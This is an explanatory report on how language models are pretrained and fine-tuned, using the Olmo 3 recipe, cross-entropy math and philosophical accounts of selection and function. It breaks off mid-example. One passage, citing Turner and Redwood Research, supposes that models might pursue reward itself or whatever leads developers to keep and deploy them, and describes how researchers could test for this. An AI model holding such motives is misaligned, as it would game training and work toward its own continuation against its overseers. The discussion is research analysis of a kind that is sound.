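# How large language models are trained in two stages, and what each stage selects for

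## The two stages that turn text into an assistant

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the same model further, on example answers and on scores for its own answers, until it behaves as an assistant. Many papers call fine-tuning in this broad sense post-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) defines post-training as "everything we do to a model after the initial autoregressive updates". Autoregressive updates are the changes made to a model as it learns to predict text piece by piece.

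### How a model learns from raw text

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. The collection of documents used for training is called the corpus. The model consists of a fixed series of arithmetic operations and a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the probabilities it outputs. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless.

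Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The kettle is on the stove." Given "The", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program checks how much went to "kettle". It does the same for "is" after "The kettle", and so on to the end of the document. The less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. The training program then applies gradient descent. It works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have lowered the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that would have lowered it, and goes on to the next batch of text.

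Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the correct prediction at each position is the token that the document contains there, so nobody has to label the text. A passage of a few thousand tokens yields a few thousand scored predictions. People still shape what the model learns by choosing the documents.

A model that has had pretraining and no later training is a base model.

### A base model and an assistant

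*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes output from the base and fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base version received the start of a story, with no request, and continued it. In the story, Linda wants a job reference from David, a former colleague who is after the same job. By the end of the passage, David has written a lukewarm reference and spoiled Linda's chances. The fine-tuned version was asked "Why do humans crave sugar?" and produced an explanation organized under headings: ripe fruit gave quick energy when calories were scarce, the brain releases dopamine after a sweet meal, and modern processed food exploits both facts.

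Given only the same question, a base model is harder to predict. On the web, that question could be the headline of an article, an item in a list of quiz questions or the first post in a forum thread, so the model might continue with an article, more quiz questions or a joke from another forum user, as well as with a good explanation. If the prompt is written as a transcript in which an assistant answers questions well, the most likely continuation is another good answer. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Fine-tuning makes the model respond like an assistant by default, without these examples.

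Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes the model. Marks and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned system is still a text predictor, and that fine-tuning mostly refines its model of one character, the Assistant. As part of their evidence, they cite the sugar answer, which uses the phrases "our ancestors" and "our biology". These phrases fit the people who wrote the training text but are false of a computer program.

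### From guessing games to reasoning models

*The Objective Wars*, a history of training methods, describes an experiment, published in 1951, in which Claude Shannon of Bell Labs had people guess the next character of a passage from the hundred or so before it. From the number of attempts they needed, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Someone who knew only the size of the alphabet would face 4.75 bits. Shannon was measuring English and did not train a model. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio trained a neural network to predict the next word, and it beat the best methods based on counting word sequences. Training took three weeks on 40 processors. OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) combined the two stages, with next-token pretraining followed by separate fine-tuning for each task, and set records on nine of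 the twelve tasks tested. GPT-3 (2020) was far larger, used the same pretraining objective, and could perform many tasks from a prompt alone. In 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on example answers and on people's rankings of its outputs, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, spread in 2025; Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates the open model DeepSeek R1 to January of that year. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer.

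### One recipe in full: Olmo 3

Most developers don't fully disclose how they train their models. Lambert distinguishes open-weight models, whose finished parameters anyone can download, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is open-source and comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of its training.

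Newer open models exist. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) covers a group of six from September 2026, and Feuer announced Marin Snowball, which had ten trillion tokens of training, in October. The five small models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from the end of November, are base models only. Olmo 3 remains a convenient example because a single report follows it from web page to assistant. These are the steps for the larger model in its "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers:

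| Step | Amount of data | What the training signal depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | The next token in a broad corpus |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs | The next token in selected and synthetic text |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | The next token in a mix rich in long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples | The next token in an example answer |
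| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | Which answer of a pair counts as better |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | A score from a checking program or a judge model |

Web pages make up 76% of the pretraining corpus, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together contribute 0.04%. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and cut 85% of them with simple rules about length, spam, repetition and language. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then rated the remaining pages for quality, and the best could appear in the corpus up to seven times. None of these filters checks whether a page's claims are true, although the quality classifier may favour reliable pages as a side effect. Training adjusted the 32-billion-parameter model's parameters once for every eight million tokens, or nearly 700,000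 times in total.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the text. Ettinger and colleagues chose text to strengthen particular skills, mainly mathematics, programming and question answering. For the smaller model, mid-training added less than 2% to the number of training tokens but raised the average score on a set of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. A further short phase trained the model to handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

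Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token in example conversations with good answers. For Olmo 3 Think, other language models wrote nearly all of the answers, including the reasoning. The developers often checked answers automatically where that was possible. For instance, they ran much of the example code against test cases and discarded what failed.

In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. People often judge which answer is better, but Ettinger and colleagues instead took the better answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a related model about fifty times smaller, assuming the larger model would usually do better. The contrast between the answers mattered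 more than the good answers themselves. In a trial with the 7-billion-parameter model, training on the pairs raised the average test score from 70.3 to 72.9, while further supervised training on the better answers alone lowered it to 64.5.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, a program compares the final result with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the reward depends on test cases, and for prompts with explicit constraints, a program checks whether the answer meets them. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, where no such program exists, so another language model scores the answer between 0 and 1, and the label "verifiable rewards" does not fit this part of the training.

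The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, the chips developers use to train these models. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million at market rates. The base model took about 47 of the 56 days.

### Where the stages run together

Early GPT models were pretrained almost entirely on ordinary human writing, but Olmo 3 was not. According to the labels in the developers' inventory, about 57% of its mid-training tokens are synthetic, which mostly means that another language model wrote or rewrote them. About 14% of the mix is worked reasoning and instructions with answers, the same kind of material that fine-tuning uses. Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of this material by training on an earlier version of the mix with and without it, keeping the number of tokens the same. The model trained with it scored higher on every group of base-model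 tests, averaging 50.7 against 48.8, with the largest gain in mathematics.

Chatbots influence the training data even earlier, when web pages are selected for pretraining. The classifier that rated the pages learned its standard of quality from collections of chatbot conversations and from plain-language explanations on the forum site Reddit, so pages that resemble an assistant's answer were more likely to enter the corpus. A small part of the mid-training data was also checked for correctness. It consists of problems whose answers a Python program can verify. OpenAI's models wrote solutions, the developers discarded the wrong ones, and the model learned from the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. Experiments on a recent base model are therefore poor evidence of what it would have learned from human text alone.

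The names of the phases are partly a convention. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, an open model from the company Hugging Face, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in three later phases that the paper groups together as mid-training, and 37.5 billion after that. Counting mid-training as pretraining gives the base model 11.2 trillion tokens, while counting it separately leaves more than a quarter of all the tokens outside the usual two stages. The order of the steps can change too. Ettinger and colleagues trained a variant called Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning or preference training in between.

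Token counts also understate how much computing now goes into fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning the model generates its own training material, which for the larger Olmo 3 took about five times as much computing as updating the model. The base model still accounted for over 90% of the computing in the original release. The developers then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. By their timings, this extension used about a tenth as much processor time as the entire base model, and they stopped for lack of computing power while scores were still rising. The split for the largest commercial models is not publicly known because, as *The Objective Wars* points out, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their pretraining recipes.

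The longer run did not improve everything. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 78.1 at the end of the extended reinforcement learning. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts about people, places and works, its score rose from 33.1 to 37.0 with preference training and then fell to 30.9. This pattern is not very surprising, since most of the rewards concerned mathematics, code and instruction following, but it shows that "better answers" can mean several things.

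Both stages can favour false statements. In the first stage, a false sentence in the corpus is still the right prediction where it appears. In the second, an example answer may contain a mistake, and a judge may prefer an answer for its polish. True answers still often do well in training, since much of what people write is true and a wrong sum fails when it is checked. But it takes a further argument to show that a model came to give true answers because they were true, rather than because they were likely or because someone approved of them. Some philosophers think that argument determines whether a model's outputs or internal states have a descriptive function, which is the function of matching how things are, so that a mismatch counts as an error.

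## What it means to say that training selects for something

Saying that a model gives true answers because they were true is a claim about causes. Philosophers of biology make claims of this kind about evolution. In 1984 one of them, Elliott Sober, used a child's toy to explain a basic distinction, in a passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and a good shake sorts them by size, with the smallest at the bottom. Balls of the same size also happen to have the same colour, and the smallest are black.

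The balls that reached the bottom were both black and small, but they got there because they were small. In Sober's terms, there was selection of the black balls, but the selection was for being small, not for being black.

### Selection of and selection for

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait in living things. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than organisms with alternative traits. There is selection of a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason. Biologists think they have excellent evidence of selection for DDT resistance in farm pests. If the resistant insects also happened to have paler wings, pale wings would spread too, even though they gave no protection from DDT.

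Traits can also change together for reasons other than chance. *From Toys to Games*, an article on how far natural selection resembles a filter, mentions pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, so they evolve together even if only one matters for survival. Something similar happens in a language model, where the same parameters contribute to many kinds of output, so an adjustment made because of one kind can alter the others.

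Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, denied that evolutionary theory could make use of "selection for". Fodor argued that such claims could be true only if a conscious agent did the choosing or there were general laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature contains neither. Sober replied that the claims are about causes, and that causal facts are enough to make them true. Fodor had in effect conceded this for a simpler case, a filter with round holes and a batch of marbles in which all the round ones are red. If there had been a round green marble, it would have gone through too, because of how the filter works. Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not also make claims about selection true.

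Fodor also pointed out that being big is not in general fitter than being small. Sober agreed, but replied that the comparison has to specify an environment. For example, in a randomly mating population where sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, there will be selection for producing equal numbers of each over producing more daughters.

Both replies apply to language models. Developers write the rule that determines how training changes the model, so working out what would have happened in a different case is often easier than it is for insects. And a claim that training selects for a trait such as politeness is incomplete until someone specifies the data and the scoring.

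### A test for training

Training selects for a property when it strengthens or keeps a disposition because the disposition has that property. One test is to ask whether an update, meaning one adjustment of the model's parameters, would have strengthened the disposition as much if that property had been different and everything else had been the same.

Suppose a program rewards a mathematics answer only when its final number matches the reference, and the model's correct answers mostly begin with "Sure". Training will make "Sure" more common, but it selects for the right number rather than for "Sure", because an answer with the right number and a different opening would have earned the same reward.

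"All else" cannot include the property's own effects. Hearts help animals survive by pumping blood, but if we held an animal's survival fixed while stopping its heart, we would conclude that pumping makes no difference. Similarly, the grading program does not check the working in a mathematics answer, but replacing a sound step with an unsound one will often change the final number, and therefore the reward. This training therefore selects for sound working to the extent that sound working produces right numbers. A bad argument that reaches the right number by luck gets the same reward as a good one.

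The test has to cover many examples, because a single example can also mislead. If an answer has the wrong number and breaks a formatting rule that the program enforces, correcting only one of these faults leaves the reward at 0, although both matter.

Truth is harder to assess than "Sure" because facts affect training through what people write. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and keep writing "Warsaw". If a developer then pretrained a model on the existing text, every update would be the same as before the move. If Poland had moved its capital in 1950, however, many sentences in the corpus would name Kraków, and the updates would have been different. The result of the test therefore depends on whether one holds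 the text fixed or lets it change with the facts. Williams thinks the probability of the words drives the updates in pretraining, and so effectively holds the text fixed. Much of the dispute over descriptive function is about whether that is the right choice.

### Functions as selected effects

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and other philosophers explain the difference by history. On their view, called the selected-effects account, a thing's function is roughly what things of that type were selected for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Neander's 1991 definition for the parts of organisms. A part's function is to do whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour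 the genes for that part.

The account shows how a thing's function can explain why the thing exists, which is puzzling at first because an effect comes after its cause. In an example from the philosopher Justin Garson (2024), zebras have stripes today partly because stripes deterred biting flies, so earlier zebras with stripes left more offspring than those without. The account also allows for malfunction. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because its function depends on its history and not on what it can do now. Philosophers who want to explain how a thought can be false have found this useful, since a false thought also fails to do what it is supposed to do.

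A trait's function can change. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that natural selection once favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function. Some versions of the account of function therefore count only recent selection. This matters for a model trained in two stages, because fine-tuning might keep a disposition for a different reason than pretraining produced it.

On a well-known rival view, held by Robert Cummins and others, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of its history. A component of a language model would then have a function as soon as it plays a role in a good explanation of what the model can do, whatever training selected for. Critics reply that this view can't adequately explain malfunction. Some supporters answer that biology can do without the concept of malfunction, and others define it as being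 statistically unusual. Anyone who infers what a model's states are supposed to do from what training selected for has to reject this view, or at least treat selected effects as a separate and legitimate kind of function.

### Learning, and the frog's mistake

Because a language model has no ancestors in Neander's sense, Williams turns to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who identifies three kinds of process that stabilize a behaviour: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. In each case, the behaviour's past outcomes help explain why the organism still tends to behave that way. A behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that stabilized it.

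Frogs flick their tongues at small, dark, moving things, including pellets that look like flies but aren't food. On Shea's account, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, since frogs kept the disposition to snap because the small dark things around them were usually flies or other food. An observer who only recorded the frog's behaviour might instead conclude that it was after small dark things and had caught one.

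Neander draws a different conclusion from almost the same facts, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains. Natural selection kept a certain state in the toad's visual system because toads that had it caught more flies. But the state does its job by responding to small, dark, moving objects, so Neander concludes that it represents those objects. On this reading, the toad's visual system represents the pellet correctly, even though the toad gets no meal.

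The counterfactual test does not rule out either view. If small dark things had not been food, snapping at them would not have helped frogs survive. If flies had been large and pale, the frogs would not have snapped at them. Being food and being small and dark are both causes, at different points in one causal chain, and we need a further principle to say which one determines the function. The chain behind a language model is longer. It runs from a fact to what people write about it, then to the tokens in the corpus, and then to the update.

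### Whether gradient descent is selection

The most obvious objection is that pretraining does not look like natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Darwin's process requires a population of organisms that vary, and their descendants must inherit at least some of that variation. Pretraining updates a single network, nearly 700,000 times for the larger Olmo 3 model, with no competing networks and no offspring. In ordinary gradient descent, each new set of parameters replaces the last, even when it is slightly worse.

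Goldstein and Levinstein, who regard training as a form of artificial selection, discuss another difference. Mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. They think this does not matter for the theory of function, because both processes set a goal and a standard for pursuing it normally or abnormally. This is a fair answer about randomness, but it does not address training's lack of a population and offspring.

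Shea's account needs neither, since learning takes place in one individual. It does need feedback, which the rewards in reinforcement learning clearly supply. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that simple learning of this kind has the same mathematical form as evolution. Suppose a learner chooses at random between two responses, A and B, with probabilities proportional to their weights, which both start at 1. Each time a response succeeds, its weight increases by 1. If only A ever succeeds, its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success and to 3/4 after two. If the weights are read as numbers of organisms, the same arithmetic describes type A spreading through a population.

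The comparison fits pretraining less well, because in pretraining the model doesn't try out a response and see whether it works. If the next token in a document is "stove" and the model gave it a probability of 2%, the update raises that probability even though "stove" wasn't the model's top guess. This resembles a child copying an adult more than a rat discovering that a lever delivers food. However, Shea counts near misses and the bad consequences of missing as feedback, and a loss can plausibly count as either. So pretraining probably qualifies as learning from feedback, but it is not a central example.

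Garson tries to cover learning and natural selection with a single definition. On this view, a trait can acquire a function when one thing outlasts another because of something it does, even if neither reproduces. For example, some neurons persist longer than others because of their size, shape or connections. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and then use the piercing cry more often. Garson counts both processes as sources of new functions.

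Defining function by persistence can attribute functions to things that have none. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but no biologist would say that a rock's hardness has a function or that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first answered that selection requires a population, a group whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. Critics then pointed out that rocks smashing together as they roll down a mountain also affect one another's chances. Garson now requires the members to be of the same type and to affect one another by using a common resource, as animals do around a pool of water. This excludes the rolling rocks, because they don't use up anything that other rocks need.

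A single network is not a population in this sense, but its possible responses might be. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training can make one token more likely only by making others less likely. Responses would then compete for probability, much as the infant's cries compete with each other. However, possible responses are not individual things that survive or die out. Even if they were, the argument would show only that the responses have functions, not that the internal states behind them do.

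Philosophers who tie functions to reproduction have another way to give functions to things that do not reproduce. Garson describes a reply by Brandon Conley that uses Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions. A synapse does not reproduce, but it can derive a function from the evolved pruning mechanism that shaped it. A model's internal states might similarly derive functions from the training program. But the program gets its own function from what its developers wanted, so the functions of the internal states would also depend on human purposes. That is a problem for a theory meant to explain all meaning without presupposing minds, but it matters less for a theory that only concerns language models.

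Developers also select in the everyday sense. During a run they save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and they can test several and keep one. They also compare recipes, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they trained Olmo 3 on mid-training mixes with and without instructions and worked reasoning. This process involves rival versions, copying and a choice between them, but the choice is coarse. It can explain why a released model does well on the tests its developers ran. But hundreds of thousands of updates shaped the model's internal states, and a few dozen comparisons are unlikely to explain their details.

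Some of this selection extends from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how a model's answers and written reasoning can enter its successors' training data. It also considers the objection that developers choose most of this material because it led to success, not because of the values it expresses. Under Sober's distinction, the objection shows only that developers are not selecting for those values, which could still reach the next model just as black balls reach the bottom of the toy.

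Pretraining is therefore not natural selection in the textbook sense, but the counterfactual test still applies, because it only identifies which properties caused an update. Anyone who reserves the word "selection" for populations can speak instead of what training strengthens and why. It is less certain whether this strengthening also confers a function. Shea's account implies that it can, Garson's implies this only if something in the network counts as a population, and Millikan's allows only a derived function.

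### The training objective, the mechanism and the goal

Knowing what training selects for does not settle how the trained model works. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who call a language model "just" a next-token predictor confuse the two. He compares training to evolution, which favoured genes that helped people survive and reproduce. The genome cannot contain a person's native language or mother's face, which vary between cultures and individuals. It could in theory contain how to walk, but it is too small for that to be worthwhile. Evolution therefore produced brains that learn, partly, on one influential theory, by predicting their next sensory input and correcting the errors. Yet a person doing a sum carries the one without thinking about reproduction or the next sensation. Similarly, AI companies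 train models by next-token prediction, but the resulting mechanisms need not resemble a table of which token tends to follow which.

Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction, because a line break is a token. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with other quantities in effect by rotating such curves. The training objective does not specify curves. In a simpler example from Anthropic, a model given "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution can continue it accurately only by getting the multiplication right.

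The comparison with evolution is enough to make Alexander's point, even if the theory about prediction in the brain is wrong. It shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated mechanism, but not which mechanism a given model has. Williams notes that a pretrained model might answer questions about capitals using an internal map of which city governs which country, or using only associations between the words.

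Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing two hypothetical models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only the first can say who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. Explaining the difference requires describing what each model learned about how words and sentences fit together. They add that if we could ignore that level, it would be hard to see why we should stop at tokens, since everything the model does is also arithmetic.

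Grzankowski and colleagues have a separate argument about function, based on two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer improved it for that use, adding colours and molds. People often use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and have largely left the formula alone, so on this view it remains a water displacer. Grzankowski and colleagues compare fine-tuned models to Play-Doh because developers later optimized them for answering questions and giving advice. The argument is much weaker for a base model, which looks more like WD-40 when someone prompts it into giving good answers.

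Training a model with rewards may not make it want reward, if it has goals at all. Alex Turner argues this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, using the example of a system rewarded for picking up trash. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as those for recognizing trash, seeking it out and putting it away. The system could therefore end up pursuing clean rooms and have no interest in its reward signal.

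Some models may still pursue reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and leads to well-rewarded behaviour without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. The same reasons support related goals, such as wanting whatever leads developers to keep and deploy the model. These ideas are part of the behavioural selection model, which predicts a system's motives based on whether they would cause behaviour that gets those motives selected. A 2026 follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this framework ignores many more specific ways motives can arise.

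Turner's trash collector shows why the question is hard to settle from the reward alone. If the room is always clean when the reward arrives, a system whose goal is clean rooms and a system whose goal is reward behave identically in training and receive identical updates. Researchers could distinguish them by creating a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior, such as one where the system could trigger the reward without touching the trash, or by examining the system's internal workings.

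## The pretraining objective and what counts as a likely continuation

Pretraining has a simpler score than most rewards. The formula fits on one line, and a little algebra shows exactly which predictions score best.

### Scoring a token and scoring a text

Write q(x) for the probability that the model gives to token x. The loss at each position, called the cross-entropy loss, depends only on the probability of the token that came next:

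loss = −log₂ q(next token)

With this logarithm, the loss is measured in bits. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one at 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, and one at 1/1,024 has a loss of 10 bits. The loss is zero for a token predicted with certainty and infinite for a token given a probability of 0. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which makes every figure about 0.69 times as large.

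The losses for single tokens add up to a score for the whole text because of the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For example, if a model reads "The kettle is" and gives "on" a probability of 1/4, then "the" 1/2, then "stove" 1/16, it gives the phrase "on the stove" a probability of 1/128. The three losses are 2, 1 and 4 bits, which add up to 7 bits, the loss for a probability of 1/128. Reducing the total loss therefore raises the probability the model gives to the whole corpus. This is why *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) can define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences, although the model outputs probabilities for only one token at a time.

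The chain rule holds for every kind of text, including a proof whose author found the last step first. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call it the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, because it guarantees that any distribution of texts could be reproduced by some next-token predictor. However, it does not guarantee that training will find that predictor.

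### Why matching the corpus gives the lowest loss

The same words can continue in several ways. Let p(x) be the share of cases in which token x follows a given context in the corpus. For a context of one word, this is simple to count. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, takes the word "that": count how often a particular word follows it, and divide by the number of times "that" occurs. The model's average loss in a context splits into two parts:

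average loss = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the entropy of the corpus in that context. It measures how unpredictable the next token is to someone who already knows all the frequencies. Shannon used his guessing game to estimate this quantity for English characters. The entropy depends only on the text, so no change to the model can reduce it.

The second part, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with q when the frequencies are p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. This follows from the fact that, for any positive y, the natural logarithm of y is at most y − 1, with equality only at y = 1. Setting y = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing over the tokens shows that −D is at most the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, which is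 at most 0.

The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context in the corpus. Any other probabilities give a higher loss, even if they favour true statements more than the corpus does.

### The capital of Australia

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in a corpus, and that "Canberra" follows 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20%. Here are the losses, in bits, for three possible models:

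| Probability of "Canberra" / "Sydney" | Loss when the text has "Canberra" | Loss when the text has "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.34 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 80/20 model has the lowest possible loss, 0.72 bits, which is the entropy of this context. The 99/1 model is closer to the truth, but its loss is 0.62 bits higher. That is worse than the loss of a model that treats the two cities as equally likely, because a confident prediction incurs a very large loss when it is wrong.

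Gradient descent then moves the truthful model towards the error. A model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. Under the cross-entropy loss, each time "Canberra" is the next token, the update pushes its raw score up in proportion to 1 − q, and each time another token comes next, the update pushes that score down in proportion to q. Over 100 occurrences, the 99/1 model gets 80 upward pushes of 0.01, totalling 0.8, and 20 downward pushes of 0.99, totalling 19.8, so the score for "Canberra" falls. At 80/20, the upward pushes total 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the downward pushes total 20 × 0.8 = 16, so they balance.

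For longer contexts, "the corpus's own frequencies" can't be taken literally. Most passages of a few dozen words occur only once, so whatever came next has a frequency of 100%, and a model that matched those counts would have memorized the corpus. Trott describes a version of this problem in older models that counted sequences of words. A longer window can improve prediction, but it also leads to overfitting, meaning that the model fits accidents of its training text. Developers want a low loss on new text of the same kind, so p is better read as how often writers of such text would continue in each way. Neural networks can estimate this because they share parameters between contexts, so a sentence about the capital of Australia can affect predictions in differently worded sentences about the same fact.

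Pretraining strengthens a true continuation because people wrote it. If the facts were different but the text stayed the same, as in the example of Poland's capital, pretraining would strengthen the same continuation. Truth affects training through its influence on what people wrote, which varies by topic. If nearly everyone who writes about a subject gets it right, the best-scoring model gives nearly all its probability to the truth. If seven in ten sentences about the Great Wall of China repeated the myth that it is visible from the Moon, the best-scoring model would give the myth a probability of 70%.

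Likely continuations can also include bad reasoning, such as familiar fallacies. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) argues that pretraining on raw text can teach a model predictable patterns of argument that do not reliably lead to correct answers.

### Likely, frequent, typical and true

"Likely" here means probable given everything earlier in the text. It is easy to confuse with three other properties.

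A frequent token occurs often in the corpus overall. *Embers of autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of "the", which is among the most frequent words in English but is very unlikely after "I wrote a". "Letter" and "book" are much more likely there, even though they are much rarer overall.

A typical text looks like an ordinary sample, but the single most likely text often doesn't. Across 100 separate occurrences of the sentence about Australia, the most likely sequence of endings is "Canberra" every time, yet its probability is only about one in five billion. An ordinary sample has around 20 "Sydney" endings. Any particular sequence with exactly 20 of them is about a trillion times less likely than the all-"Canberra" sequence, but there are more than 10²⁰ such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 10%.

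A program that runs a language model can either draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities or always take the most likely one. Random drawing makes the 80/20 model name Sydney one time in five. Always taking the most likely token makes it name Canberra every time, so its answers are more accurate than the corpus, but the same method would make a model repeat the Great Wall myth every time. The 20% on "Sydney" is a prediction about text and need not match any doubt about which city is the capital. This report later discusses calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy.

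The kind of document can also make a false continuation likely. In an exam's answer key, the token after "The capital of Australia is" is almost certainly "Canberra". In a multiple-choice question on the exam paper, "Sydney" is an obvious wrong option. A character in a novel may say "Sydney" as a bluff. In a forum thread about embarrassing mistakes at work, "Sydney" could well be more likely than "Canberra".

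Pretraining favours models that can tell these contexts apart. Suppose half of the sentences about Australia's capital are in reference works and exam keys, where "Canberra" follows 98% of the time, and the other half are in forum posts and fictional dialogue, where it follows 62% of the time, so the overall share is still 80%. A model that ignores the source has an average loss of at least 0.72 bits, while one that recognizes the source and adjusts its probabilities can reach 0.55. The same training that leads a model to give the error some probability on average can therefore also make it nearly certain of the right answer when the text looks like an exam key. This helps explain why a base model gives better answers after a transcript full of good ones.

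### Training on real text and generating new text

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it. In *next token prediction*, Raschka explains that the program that loads the data shifts a sequence of tokens by one position to create the targets. With five tokens, the first four are the inputs and the last four are the targets. Even if the model gave the real third token a probability of 2%, it still uses that token to predict the fourth. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

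When the model generates text, a program picks each token using the model's probabilities instead of taking it from a real text. The program adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result, so a mistake becomes part of the context for everything that follows. In the example with two kinds of source, a text that has just named Sydney has a 95% chance of coming from the less careful half of the corpus. A model that matched the corpus perfectly would therefore give further mistakes a higher probability than before.

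Critics of next-token prediction, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, have argued that errors accumulate in this way. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this objection is correct but limited. It applies to a model that has learned to predict each next token well and makes errors only when generating text, so the model could correct them by checking its answer and going back. They are concerned that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token well in the first place.

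They demonstrate this with a small puzzle. Several paths lead out from a central point, and each point has a number. The model receives a list of all the links in random order, along with the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one path), and has to write out the points from start to goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because the path has no branches after that. Working backwards from the goal is easy, since only one link leads into each point.

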